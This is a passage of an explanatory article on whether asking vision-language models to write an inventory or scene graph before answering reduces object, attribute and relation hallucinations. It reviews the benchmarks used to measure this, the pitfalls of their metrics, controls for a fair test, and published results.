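# Asking vision-language models to list objects, attributes and relations before answering: does it reduce hallucination?

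## What the method is and which errors it is meant to prevent

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photograph and ask how many people are standing in the doorway, or whether the cup on the desk is full. The answers read well and are often right, but they sometimes include details that the image does not show. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

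One remedy for hallucination changes only the prompt. The user asks the model to first write an inventory, which is a list of the visible objects, their attributes and their relations, and then to answer the question with that inventory in its context. An inventory is self-made if the same model writes both the inventory and the answer.

Vendors already recommend something similar. Google Cloud's *Design multimodal prompts*, a guide for developers, advises having the model describe the images before it does the task. In the guide's example, the model gets four pictures (a person packing a suitcase, an empty mall hallway, three rolls of toilet paper, dark clouds over the sea) and a question about what they have in common. When it answers directly, it says that all four are landscape photographs. When it is told to describe the images in detail first, it says that all four show places or situations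 in between two others, which is at least defensible, though the sample description mentions only one roll of toilet paper. Anthropic's sample code includes a photograph of nine dogs in which its model Claude counted ten, followed by a revised prompt that tells the model to analyze every part of the image before answering. Both vendors ask for a free-prose description rather than an inventory with fixed fields. The description serves the same purpose, but a single worked example does not test whether it works.

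### From image to answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connecting network and a language model. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual encoder, which cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and then refines the vectors together so that each includes information about its surroundings. The connecting network converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for text. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, it also merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The network's output vectors are called visual tokens. Software also splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector.

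The number of patches sets a rough limit on detail. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra model covers an image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes 1,024 of them. An object 60 pixels across touches between four and nine patches.

The Qwen and LLaVA models used in much of the research place visual tokens and text tokens in one sequence, a design that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes for the LLaVA family of open models. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Polymer Property Prediction* (2025) describes both this design and one that keeps the image outside the sequence and adds separate layers through which the language model accesses it. Llama-3.2-Vision uses the second design.

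Attention lets each position in a sequence draw on others. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where qᵢ is the query of *i*, kⱼ is the key of *j*, and *d* is the length of those vectors. The weights add up to one, and position *i* receives the weighted sum of the values. A mask blocks later positions, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model repeats this process across many parallel "heads" and layers. Newer models reduce the computation this takes. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as using full attention in only one layer in four, and a linear variant that needs less computation in the other three.

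Writing happens one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the sequence and starts again. The probability of a whole answer t₁ … tₙ is therefore a product of single steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, prompt) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | image, prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The method uses the last part of that expression, the text the model has already written, which is input for what it writes next. If the model writes "cup, on, table" before it answers, the answer tokens can attend to those words just as they attend to the user's question and the visual tokens. Because the attention weights in each head add up to one, any weight given to the written words is unavailable for the image.

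### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a claim in the output that the image contradicts or does not support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) gives its annotators nearly the same definition. It also tells them to count a factual claim that nobody could verify from the image as a hallucination, but not an expression of uncertainty such as "it looks like".

Researchers usually sort hallucinations by what the false claim is about:

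- An object hallucination names a thing that is not there. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, show a captioning model that put a mirror on top of a chest of drawers, in a picture with no mirror.
- An attribute hallucination gives a visible object a wrong property. The example in *GLSim* (2025) is a blue car that the model calls red.
- A relation hallucination misstates how objects stand to one another. *GLSim* has a cat "sitting on a table" when the cat is under it.

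*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) already divided hallucinations into object, attribute and relation errors. The division is workable, but papers draw its boundaries differently, especially for counting. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, treat quantity as an attribute, whereas *HalDec-Bench* (2026) makes number a separate category and also separates location and direction from relation. Two papers that report on "attribute hallucination" may therefore have measured different things.

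False claims also differ in how they relate to the image. Some are fabricated, meaning that nothing in the image corresponds to them. Han and colleagues show a caption in which the open model LLaVA-v1.5 added a nonexistent potted plant to a living room. Others are contradicted, meaning that the thing is in the image but differs from what the text says about it, as with the blue car. An omission in a description, such as a spoon that the image shows but the text never mentions, is not a hallucination because it makes no false claim. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* makes the same distinction.

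*Two Causes, Not One* (2025) uses "omission hallucination" slightly differently, for a model that answers "no" when asked whether an image contains a spoon that is there. That answer does count as a hallucination, because it is a claim that the image contradicts. POPE, a common test of object hallucination, is made up of yes/no questions of this form. The distinction matters for inventories because a list that leaves out the spoon contains no false statement, but an answer that relies on the list may then falsely deny that the spoon is there.

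Hallucinations tend to be plausible, such as a mirror on a chest of drawers, which makes them hard to catch by reading the text alone. Han and colleagues trace part of the problem to associations the language model learned from its training text, such as yellow bananas and cats on couches. Dai and colleagues used CHAIR, which measures how many of the objects mentioned in a description are absent from the image, and found at least one invented object in roughly a tenth of the sentences that 2022 captioning models produced. Models have improved a great deal since, but OpenAI still warns in its current guide that its models may give approximate counts, have trouble locating objects precisely, and generate incorrect descriptions.

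### Inventories, scene graphs and chain-of-thought prompting

The most structured form of inventory is the scene graph. Its nodes are objects with their attributes, and its edges are relations between pairs of objects. In an image of a table with a stack of books lying on a laptop, the objects are the table, laptop and books; "stacked" is an attribute of the books; and the relations are the triplets "books, on, laptop" and "laptop, on, table". Computer vision researchers used scene graphs long before anyone prompted a model to write one, but people had to annotate them by hand, at some cost. Visual Genome, a well-known collection, has only about 100,000 images with graphs.

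Listing what is in an image before answering builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which was developed for text. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to write intermediate steps before its final answer, either by showing it worked examples or by telling it to reason step by step. In an arithmetic problem, for example, the model can attend to a subtotal it has already written. An inventory of objects, attributes and relations applies the same technique to perception, but its errors are harder to detect from the text. A reader can often catch a bad deduction by comparing it with the earlier steps, whereas catching a false line in an inventory requires checking the image.

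In *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), Mitra, Huang and colleagues combined chain-of-thought prompting with scene graphs by having the model write its own scene graph as the intermediate step. They were responding to earlier studies, which found that vision-language models tend to treat an image as a "bag of objects": they register which objects are present but lose track of which attributes belong to which object and how the objects relate. Such a model may confuse books on a laptop with a laptop on books. Requiring the model to list attributes and relations should make it attend to them.

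A model with a bag-of-objects problem is assumed to identify the right objects. The finding therefore gives a reason to expect the method to reduce attribute and relation hallucinations, but hardly any reason to expect fewer invented objects. However, POPE and CHAIR measure invented objects, and *GLSim* focuses on object existence, citing a lack of good tests for attribute and relation hallucinations in free-form text. Mitra and colleagues tested general accuracy, not hallucination.

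### The argument for listing first

The case for an inventory comes down to three premises:

1. The model's internal states hold more about the image than its direct answers use.
2. Writing those details down makes them available to the answer.
3. The answer then follows what the model wrote.

There is good evidence that models encode visual information they don't use in their answers. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked models the same counting question about paired pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Over 197 pairs, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 138 of the ordinary pictures right and only 6 of the edited ones. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read the count from the model's internal states at each layer. When the model gave the familiar count instead of the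 true one, a probe had favored the true count at some intermediate layer in about half of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B version. The familiar count overtook the true one only in the later layers.

Similarly, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that models answered at chance level on visual tasks even though their vision encoders held the right information. They place the bottleneck in the language model. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), altering the region that a question was about left the output unchanged on 40% to 97% of samples, even when a probe on the vision encoder detected the alteration. These experiments show that there is visual information to recover, but none of them tested whether asking for an inventory recovers it.

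Han and colleagues come closer to that, since they varied the form of the request. LLaVA-v1.5 included the potted plant in its long caption but answered "no" when they asked it directly whether the image contained one. In a manual check, 94% of the 7B version's denials that an object was present were correct. What a model reports clearly depends on how the user asks. But the short answer was the better one here, and an inventory is longer than a yes or a no. The inventory also has to pass through the same late layers that turned three legs into two, so the premise is weak because the list itself may be false.

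The most direct support for the claim that writing makes details available comes from Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B artificial scenes of six or seven colored shapes, asked how many had a given color, and told it to reason before answering. Accuracy fell when they blocked only the attention from newly generated tokens to the visual tokens. The block made no difference to accuracy when the prompt also listed every object's attributes without giving the count, but accuracy fell again when that list omitted the colors. They found a similar contrast on photographs, using scene-graph listings, once they had also blocked the question's tokens from attending to the image. The experiments measured accuracy rather than hallucination, and the researchers supplied accurate lists, so the results concern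 what text can carry, not what a model's own list will contain.

The experiment with the withheld colors also shows the method's weak point, which is that the list may leave out what matters. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in conversations about an image, where the model's earlier replies could replace the image for facts they had stated, but not reliably for facts they had not. In the paper's example, a picture shows a red mug and a clock. The first question is about what is on the table, and the system discards its data on the clock to save memory. Two turns later, the user asks for the time. An inventory written without regard to the question may likewise lack the information needed to answer it. Coverage is whether the inventory mentions what the question asks about. Mitra and colleagues let the model see the question before it wrote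 the graph, so their inventory is question-conditioned.

The remaining premise is that the answer will follow the text. Osaka and colleagues tested this too, in scenes where the model had to state the colors itself. Partway through the response, they replaced the stored image data with data from a recolored scene. They saw the model's answers shift toward the count in the recolored scene only when it had not yet written the colors down. They leave open whether the writing caused this or whether the model had already settled on an answer. Either way, the image had much less influence on the answer once the relevant facts were in the text. This does no harm if the list is correct. But if the model has wrongly written "ostrich, two legs", the answer may well rest on those words, and the list will have drawn the model away from the image, which is the only thing that could have corrected the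 error.

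## How to measure whether an inventory reduced hallucination

Only experiments can settle whether an inventory prevents more errors than it causes, and their results depend heavily on what they count. Each standard test detects only some of the errors an inventory might prevent or cause.

### POPE: yes/no questions about objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it from 500 photographs in MSCOCO, a large image collection whose annotators labeled 80 kinds of object. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects that it shows and three about objects that it doesn't. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

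- Random questions name any absent object.
- Popular questions name the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- Adversarial questions name the absent objects that most often appear alongside the things in the picture, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a laptop.

A fuller version covers three image collections and has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

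POPE has no questions about attributes or relations, and some of its labels are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the MSCOCO images and found that the errors were unevenly spread across the groups of questions and that correcting them changed the model rankings. Label errors could be a particular problem when testing inventories, because a model that lists a picture's contents may find a small object that the annotators missed, and POPE will then score its correct "yes" as a hallucination.

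Scoring also depends on a program finding the "yes" or "no" in each response, which Li and colleagues did by matching words. If the response opens with an inventory, a word-matching program may mistake the "no" in "no people visible" for the answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) audits this extraction step and finds that the choice of which tokens count as an answer confounds the scores. A test of inventories should therefore have the model put its answer on a separate line and score only that line.

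### What accuracy hides

Papers often summarize POPE results as accuracy, which mixes two kinds of error. Recall is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers "yes", so the miss rate is one minus recall. The true-no rate is the share of questions about absent objects that it answers "no". When half the questions have the answer "yes",

accuracy = ½ × recall + ½ × true-no rate

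and therefore

true-no rate = 2 × accuracy − recall

false-yes rate = 1 − true-no rate

Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.37% and a recall of 93.33% for InstructBLIP, an early open model, on the adversarial questions. Its true-no rate was 2 × 74.37 − 93.33 = 55.41%, so it said "yes" to about 45% of the absent objects. This false-yes rate, calculated the same way, was 31% on the popular questions and 16% on the random ones, with almost the same recall. A false-yes rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which questions it used.

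Accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 about objects in the image and 50 about absent objects, first directly and then after writing an inventory.

| | Right on 50 present objects | Right on 50 absent objects | Accuracy | False-yes rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45 | 35 | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Answer after an inventory | 33 | 45 | 78% | 10% | 34% |

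Accuracy falls by two points, although the number of invented objects drops from 15 to 5. The model now more often denies objects that are there, and these false "no" answers rise from 5 to 17. They are hallucinations too, so the total number of false answers rises from 20 to 22. Someone who mainly wants to stop a model from inventing things might well accept that trade, but someone who uses it to find hazards in photographs should not, because it now misses more of the objects that are there.

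Accuracy can also rise while fabrication gets worse. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE, a method that penalizes words the model would have written without seeing the image. On the random questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 86.66% with ordinary beam search to 88.96% with SAFE. All of the gain came from higher recall, which rose from 76.13% to 82.06%. The false-yes rate also rose, from about 2.1% to 3.7%.

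Those two rates do not come from the simple formula. The accuracy, precision and recall that Zhao and colleagues report for these questions fit together only if about 51.6% of the answers are "yes" (precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right). If *s* is the share of questions whose answer is "yes", the general formula is

true-no rate = (accuracy − *s* × recall) / (1 − *s*)

The difference is small here, but on a test with mostly "no" questions the simple formula would be badly wrong.

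### Saying "no" more often

A low false-yes rate proves little by itself, because a model that answers "no" to every question never invents an object. That model's accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. Li and colleagues chose F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as their main measure. A model that always answers "yes", as MultiModal-GPT did on the popular and adversarial questions, also has 50% accuracy but gets an F1 score of 66.67.

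A change in how readily the model says "yes" can look like better perception. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* includes a correction that uniformly suppresses "yes" without helping the model see the image better. On POPE's adversarial questions, it raised precision from 86.6% to 92.2% and lowered recall from 78.3% to 72.5%. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the false-yes rate fell by half, from about 12% to 6%, while accuracy stayed at about 83%.

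The shift can also be toward "yes". *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive decoding, a family of methods that adjust the model's word probabilities by comparing them with those from a degraded input. On random MSCOCO questions, where the model said "yes" too rarely, a contrastive method called VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, which raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from another collection, where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, which lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), adding one tuned constant to LLaVA-v1.5-7B's preference for "yes" raised its accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, above the best contrastive method's 85.89%.

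Inventories seem especially likely to cause such a shift, because a model that relies on a list may answer "no" about anything the list leaves out. The cleanest check is to adjust the model's probabilities for direct answers by a constant until those answers contain the same share of "yes" as the answers given after an inventory. If the false-yes and miss rates then match, the inventory has made the model say "yes" less often without making it better at distinguishing what is in the image from what isn't. Without access to the probabilities, a paper can at least report both rates and the share of "yes" answers.

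### CHAIR and the length of a description

CHAIR measures fabrication in free text. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two forms:

CHAIR per object = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per description = descriptions with at least one invented object / all descriptions

They designed the per-description score for single-sentence captions, so papers often call it the sentence-level score. One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture without a bench. It mentions three objects, one of them invented, so its per-object score is 0.33 and its per-description score is 1. A program finds the objects by matching words, using a synonym list that maps "player" to "person" and a rule that keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. It then compares them with MSCOCO's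 object labels and with human-written captions for the same image.

CHAIR can score an inventory directly, or a description that the model writes after one. It recognizes only the 80 labeled kinds of object, so it misses an invented doorknob. It also ignores anything the text leaves out, and it doesn't check attributes or relations, so a list with every color and position wrong could still get a perfect score.

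The bigger weakness is that the scores vary with text length. Li and colleagues asked the same models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". LLaVA's average length went from 64 to 91 words, and the share of its texts with an invented object went from 32.7% to 62.7%. Longer texts give the model more chances to err, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%.

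A prompt can therefore improve CHAIR by making the model write less. For example, *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called VTI cut the per-description score from 53% to 36%, but its captions were 18% shorter and its per-object score was no better than the untreated model's. Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, point out that an empty caption would have almost no hallucinations. They combine CHAIR with recall, here the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. With equal weights, their score is the harmonic mean of recall and one minus CHAIR, which is high only when both are. A length-adjusted comparison can also reveal that a method barely helps. SAFE's captions had 16.0 hallucinated tokens per hundred, against 16.2 for beam search.

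An inventory can make the final answer shorter or longer, and either change can affect its hallucination score. If the model leaves most of the description in the inventory, its answer may be short and score well for that reason. If it copies every entry into the answer, the answer gets longer and may score worse.

CHAIR and POPE can disagree, so one cannot replace the other. Li and colleagues found them consistent, as InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects that it said were absent when asked. But *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a case where they disagreed. The experiment altered a model's internal activations on 108 photographs to represent an object that was absent. False "yes" answers rose from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and adding an unrelated object had a similar effect. Captions never mentioned the absent object before the intervention, but up to 87%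 did afterward. A prompt that leaves POPE scores unchanged may therefore still change the model's descriptions.

### Tests that go beyond objects

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers attributes and relations as well as objects. It has 1,004 images with labels for 337 kinds of object. In one part, the model describes each image, and the description is scored with CHAIR and with Cover, which is the share of labeled objects that the description mentions. In another part, the model answers yes/no questions about existence, attributes (state, number and action) and relations.

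AMBER's relation questions all ask whether two objects are in direct contact. A model that confuses a laptop on books with books on a laptop can answer them all correctly, since the objects touch in both cases. AMBER also tests attributes and relations only through yes/no questions, so it cannot be used to find false attributes in a written inventory.

All of AMBER's existence questions have the answer "no". AMBER computes precision and recall on the "no" questions, whereas POPE computes them on the "yes" questions, so the POPE formula doesn't apply. The false-yes rate on AMBER's existence questions is one minus recall. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, had a recall of 89.6%, so it said "yes" to 10.4% of the questions about absent objects. A model that always said "no" would get a perfect score on this part.

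*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is better protected against a bias towards answering "yes". It contains 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions. The researchers edited 181 of the images by hand so that the correct answer to a question changes. They report ordinary accuracy and question-pair accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for every version of the image. A model that always says "yes" therefore gets no credit for a pair whose answers differ. GPT-4V had the best question-pair accuracy at the time, 31.42%. The test also measures how far the model's share of "yes" answers departs from the true share, and what proportion of its wrong answers are "yes". Any yes/no test could use these two checks for bias.

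However, HallusionBench is a poor test of whether an inventory prevents false claims about objects, attributes and relations. One of its questions is whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and about 16% of its questions come with no image. A model may get such questions wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. If an inventory raises the score, the gain may come from better reasoning.

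Triplet-level scoring is the closest match to what an inventory contains. In Tri-HE, from Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*, the model gives free-form answers to 1,226 questions about 300 images. GPT-4 then breaks each answer into triplets and judges whether each triplet follows from a scene graph of the image. The hallucination rate of an answer is

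hallucinated triplets / all triplets in the answer

and the test averages this over all questions. The judge also decides whether the fault lies in an object or in the relation. For five of the seven open models in the main comparison, relation errors were more common. LLaVA-1.5, for example, had a rate of 17.3% for objects and 21.8% for relations.

Tri-HE's definition of hallucination is awkward for testing inventories because it excludes some mistakes that listing relations should prevent. If the objects and the relation all occur somewhere in the scene graph but the answer combines them wrongly, Wu and colleagues call that a "prediction error" and not a hallucination. For example, "laptop, on, books" would be a prediction error if the picture shows books on a laptop. The GPT-4 judge may still flag such triplets in practice, since it checks whether the whole triplet follows from the graph.

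A judge's scores also depend on the reference it is given. *Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, describes a model that correctly answers "four labradoodle puppies" but loses points because the judge's caption says only "four puppies". Inventories contain many such details, so a judge with a sparse reference would penalize them for being thorough. Wu and colleagues checked their judge against people and found correlations from 0.43 to 0.81, depending on which model had written the answers. Those correlations are high enough to compare averages for most models, but not to trust single verdicts.

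*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generates its questions automatically from either an image or a caption. On questions from MSCOCO captions, GPT-4V had an F1 score of 88.6 for objects, 79.8 for attributes and 58.3 for relations. Yan and colleagues suggest that relations are harder because they involve more than one object. Their scoring may add to the gap, because if a model wrongly answers whether there is a bike, FIHA also marks its answers about the bike's color and position wrong. On AMBER, GPT-4V did about as well on relations (83.2) as on attributes (82.2). The direct contact that AMBER tests is evidently easier to judge than the wider range of relations in FIHA, so "relation hallucination" scores from different tests are not comparable.

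### Fixes and breaks

All these scores are averages, and an average can stay still while many individual answers change. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), which tested self-made free descriptions, concludes that their usefulness varies from question to question. To see this, an experimenter has to compare the two answers to each question. A fix is a wrong answer that the prompt makes right, and a break is a right answer that it makes wrong. The 100 constructed questions from earlier might divide like this:

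| | Right after an inventory | Wrong after an inventory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when answered directly | 66 | 14 (breaks) | 80 |
| Wrong when answered directly | 12 (fixes) | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The change in accuracy is fixes minus breaks, divided by the number of questions, which here is (12 − 14) / 100, or minus two points. A difference of 12 against 14 could easily be chance. But suppose that 11 of the fixes and only one of the breaks concern absent objects, while one fix and 13 breaks concern present ones. Both splits are very unlikely to be chance, and together they indicate a consistent shift toward "no" that isn't visible in the overall change in accuracy.

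The table also shows why a prompt that helps a weak model may hurt a strong one. Here the inventory fixes 60% of the wrong answers and breaks 17.5% of the right ones. If *a* is the accuracy of the direct answers, *f* the fix rate and *b* the break rate, the inventory raises accuracy only when

*f* × (1 − *a*) > *b* × *a*

At these rates, an inventory breaks even for a model that is about 77% accurate without it. A model that is already 95% accurate would lose more correct answers than it gained, because it has few errors to fix.

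### Controls for a fair test

An inventory adds text, takes up space between the image and the answer, and prompts the model to work through the problem. Any of these might change the answer even if the contents of the list did nothing. A fair test therefore needs several comparisons, on the same images and questions:

- No inventory. The model answers directly. If its output varies between runs, the experimenter should run this condition twice, to see how many fixes and breaks occur without any change of prompt.
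- Neutral filler of equal length. If irrelevant text has the same effect as the inventory, the effect comes from length or position.
- Another image's inventory. This keeps the format and style but makes the contents wrong. If the answers improve just as much, the model isn't using the facts in the list. If they get much worse, it is following the list even against the image.
- The same words, shuffled. The object names survive, but the links between objects, attributes and relations do not. If this works as well as the original, the structure contributes nothing.
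- Plain step-by-step prompting. If "think step by step" does equally well, there is no special benefit in listing objects, attributes and relations.

In the filler, swapped and shuffled conditions, the experimenter supplies the text, so the model should write the real inventory in one call and receive it in the prompt of a second call, where it answers the question. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from who wrote the text and when, rather than from what it contains. If the inventory is conditioned on the question, the swapped list should also come from a model that saw the same question, or it may fail merely because it is off topic.

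### Whether the inventory's own errors count

The remaining choice is whether to score the answer alone or everything the model wrote. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong when it answers directly. It then writes an inventory of 20 entries before each answer, two of them false, and gets only 10 questions wrong. Counting each answer as one claim, there are three ways to compare the results:

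| | Direct answer | With an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 10% |
| False claims per response | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of all claims that are false | 20% | 10% |

The inventory halves hallucination by the first and third measures but increases it tenfold by the second. The third is easy to manipulate, because a model can lower its share of errors by adding safe entries such as "sky, blue".

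Whether false entries in an inventory count as hallucinations should depend on who reads it. If software discards the inventory and passes on only the answer, false entries matter only if they make the answer worse. If the user sees the inventory, they are false claims like any others in the output, and the user may well rely on them. Experimenters can avoid the dispute by reporting errors in the answer and in the inventory separately, along with the inventory's length and coverage. They have to apply the same rule to the controls, so if false inventory entries count, false statements in step-by-step reasoning do too.

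## How to write the inventory prompt

Compositional Chain-of-Thought, a method from Mitra and colleagues, is a good reference for writing an inventory prompt because several later papers use it as the baseline to beat. It takes two calls to the same model and no extra training. The researchers also changed the prompt one element at a time, so their results give some evidence for each choice. That evidence concerns accuracy, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and not hallucination; neither the paper nor its supplement reports POPE or CHAIR scores.

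### The two calls

The first call gives the model the image, the question and a request for a scene graph:

graph = f(image, question, graph request)

The second call gives it the image again, along with the graph, a sentence telling it to use both, the question, and an instruction on the form of the answer:

answer = f(image, graph, context sentence, question, answer format)

Here *f* is the model, which is the same in both calls.

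In a constructed example, a photograph shows a desk under a window. A closed laptop lies on the desk with two books stacked on it, and a white cup, half full of tea, stands on the books. An empty blue cup lies on its side next to the laptop, and a coat hangs over the chair. The user asks which cup is empty. A model with the bag-of-objects problem might answer that the white one is.

After the image, the first prompt could read:

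```
Which cup is empty, the one on the books or the one beside the laptop?

Write a scene graph of this image in JSON. Include:
1. the objects that matter for the question
2. the attributes of those objects that matter for the question
3. the relations between those objects
```

JSON is a common text format for structured data. A correct graph would look something like this:

```json
{
  "objects": [
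    {"id": "cup_1", "attributes": ["white", "half full"]},
    {"id": "cup_2", "attributes": ["blue", "empty", "on its side"]},
    {"id": "books", "attributes": ["stacked"]},
    {"id": "laptop", "attributes": ["closed"]}
  ],
  "relations": [
    {"subject": "cup_1", "relation": "on", "object": "books"},
    {"subject": "books", "relation": "on", "object": "laptop"},
    {"subject": "cup_2", "relation": "beside", "object": "laptop"}
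  ]
}
```

The coat, the chair and the window are missing because the question doesn't need them. The second prompt contains the image and this graph, followed by:

```
Use the image and scene graph as context and answer the following question:
Which cup is empty?
A. The cup on the books
B. The cup beside the laptop
Answer with the letter only.
```

The model can now find "empty" in the entry for cup_2 and "beside, laptop" in the relation that starts with cup_2, so the answer is B.

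The original request doesn't specify a layout for the JSON, so the labels cup_1 and cup_2 are an addition. Without them, "cup, on, books" could refer to either cup. Labels probably matter most for counting. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied graphs of simulated houses that recorded kinds of object but not individual objects. A simple rule-based program that used only those graphs got 5% to 11% of the counting questions right, whereas always answering "two" would have got 63.1% right. Missing objects and missing labels both contributed to the program's low scores.

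The answer format depends on the task, so the user can change or drop the last line of the prompt for a short answer or a long description. On LLaVA-Bench, a small test of long conversational answers, Mitra and colleagues instead had the model answer first, then write the graph, and then improve its answer. The gain for LLaVA-1.5-13B was small, 1.4 points in the main results and 0.3 in the supplement's discussion.

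Some versions of the prompt also show the answer options in the first call, as the template in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) does. This seems unwise if the aim is to prevent hallucination, because wrong options often name things that aren't in the picture. For example, a model given the option "the cup in the sink" may well list a sink that isn't there.

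### What the method achieved in 2023

The results that drew attention were on Winoground, a benchmark of 400 sets, each with two images and two captions. The captions in a set use much the same words in a different order. For example, one image shows a bottle in water and the other shows water in a bottle. The group score is the share of sets in which the model matches all the images and captions correctly.

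| Winoground group score (%) | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Scene graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.3 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Sphinx | 16.3 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 33.5 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

All four models did best with the graph, but GPT-4V got most of its gain from simply being asked to think step by step. The graph added another 2.3 points for GPT-4V, or about nine sets out of 400, and four sets for Sphinx, an open model. Some failures also look like the ones the graph should prevent. Even with a graph, LLaVA-1.5 wrote for both of two wrestling pictures that the masked wrestler was hitting the unmasked one.

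The graph had a clearer advantage over step-by-step prompting on the image questions of SEEDBench, a large multiple-choice test. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 68.2% answering directly, 66.7% with step-by-step prompting and 69.7% with a graph. GPT-4V scored 69.1%, 72.5% and 74.0%, respectively.

The Winoground scores are sensitive to how researchers extract the answer. For the image and group scores, Mitra and colleagues had each model write its reasoning about each image and caption, and then had GPT-4 pick out the intended answer from that reasoning. In *COCO-Tree*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B without any graph. Its group score was 17.50 when they scored its generated words by exact match, and 29.25 when they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. That difference is larger than any gain in the table above.

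The largest reported gain was much smaller when a second team ran the same comparison. Mitra and colleagues reported that the graph raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 47.3 to 61.2 on questions about WHOOPS!, a set of 500 synthetic images that defy common sense, such as a cactus growing out of an icy pool. In *Zero-Shot Vision Language Reasoning via Dual-layer Scene Graph Chain of Thoughts*, Bansal, Kapoor and Pandey (2026) found that the score rose from 59.18 to 60.45. The two teams' scores are close with a graph but differ by about 12 points without one. Much of the original gain may therefore reflect how Mitra and colleagues obtained or scored the answers without a graph.

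The gains on somewhat newer models are also modest. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Comprehensive Scene Understanding*, wrote 4,000 questions about scenes photographed both by a head-mounted camera and by an observer. Compositional Chain-of-Thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.90% to 63.74% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 59.80% to 60.18%. Gemini's accuracy changed more on some types of question. On those asked from the observer's side, it gained 4.5 points on counting but lost 2.9 on spatial relations. The graphs often listed one object twice because it appeared in both pictures.

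The graph also lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on GQA and 0.6 points on VL-Checklist. Mitra and colleagues attribute this to the tests' images, which come largely from MSCOCO and Visual Genome, both heavily used to train models. If they are right, an inventory probably won't help LLaVA-1.5 much on POPE either, because POPE also uses MSCOCO photographs.

### What changing one element did

Most of the evidence on how to write the prompt comes from testing a single model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, on SEEDBench. The table gives the average accuracy for each version of the prompt.

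| Version of the prompt | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Scene graph of 256 tokens | 72.1 |
| Scene graph of 128 tokens | 71.9 |
| Scene graph of 512 tokens | 71.6 |
| Scene graph of 1,024 tokens | 71.5 |
| Graph without objects | 71.4 |
| Graph without relations | 71.1 |
| Graph without attributes | 70.7 |
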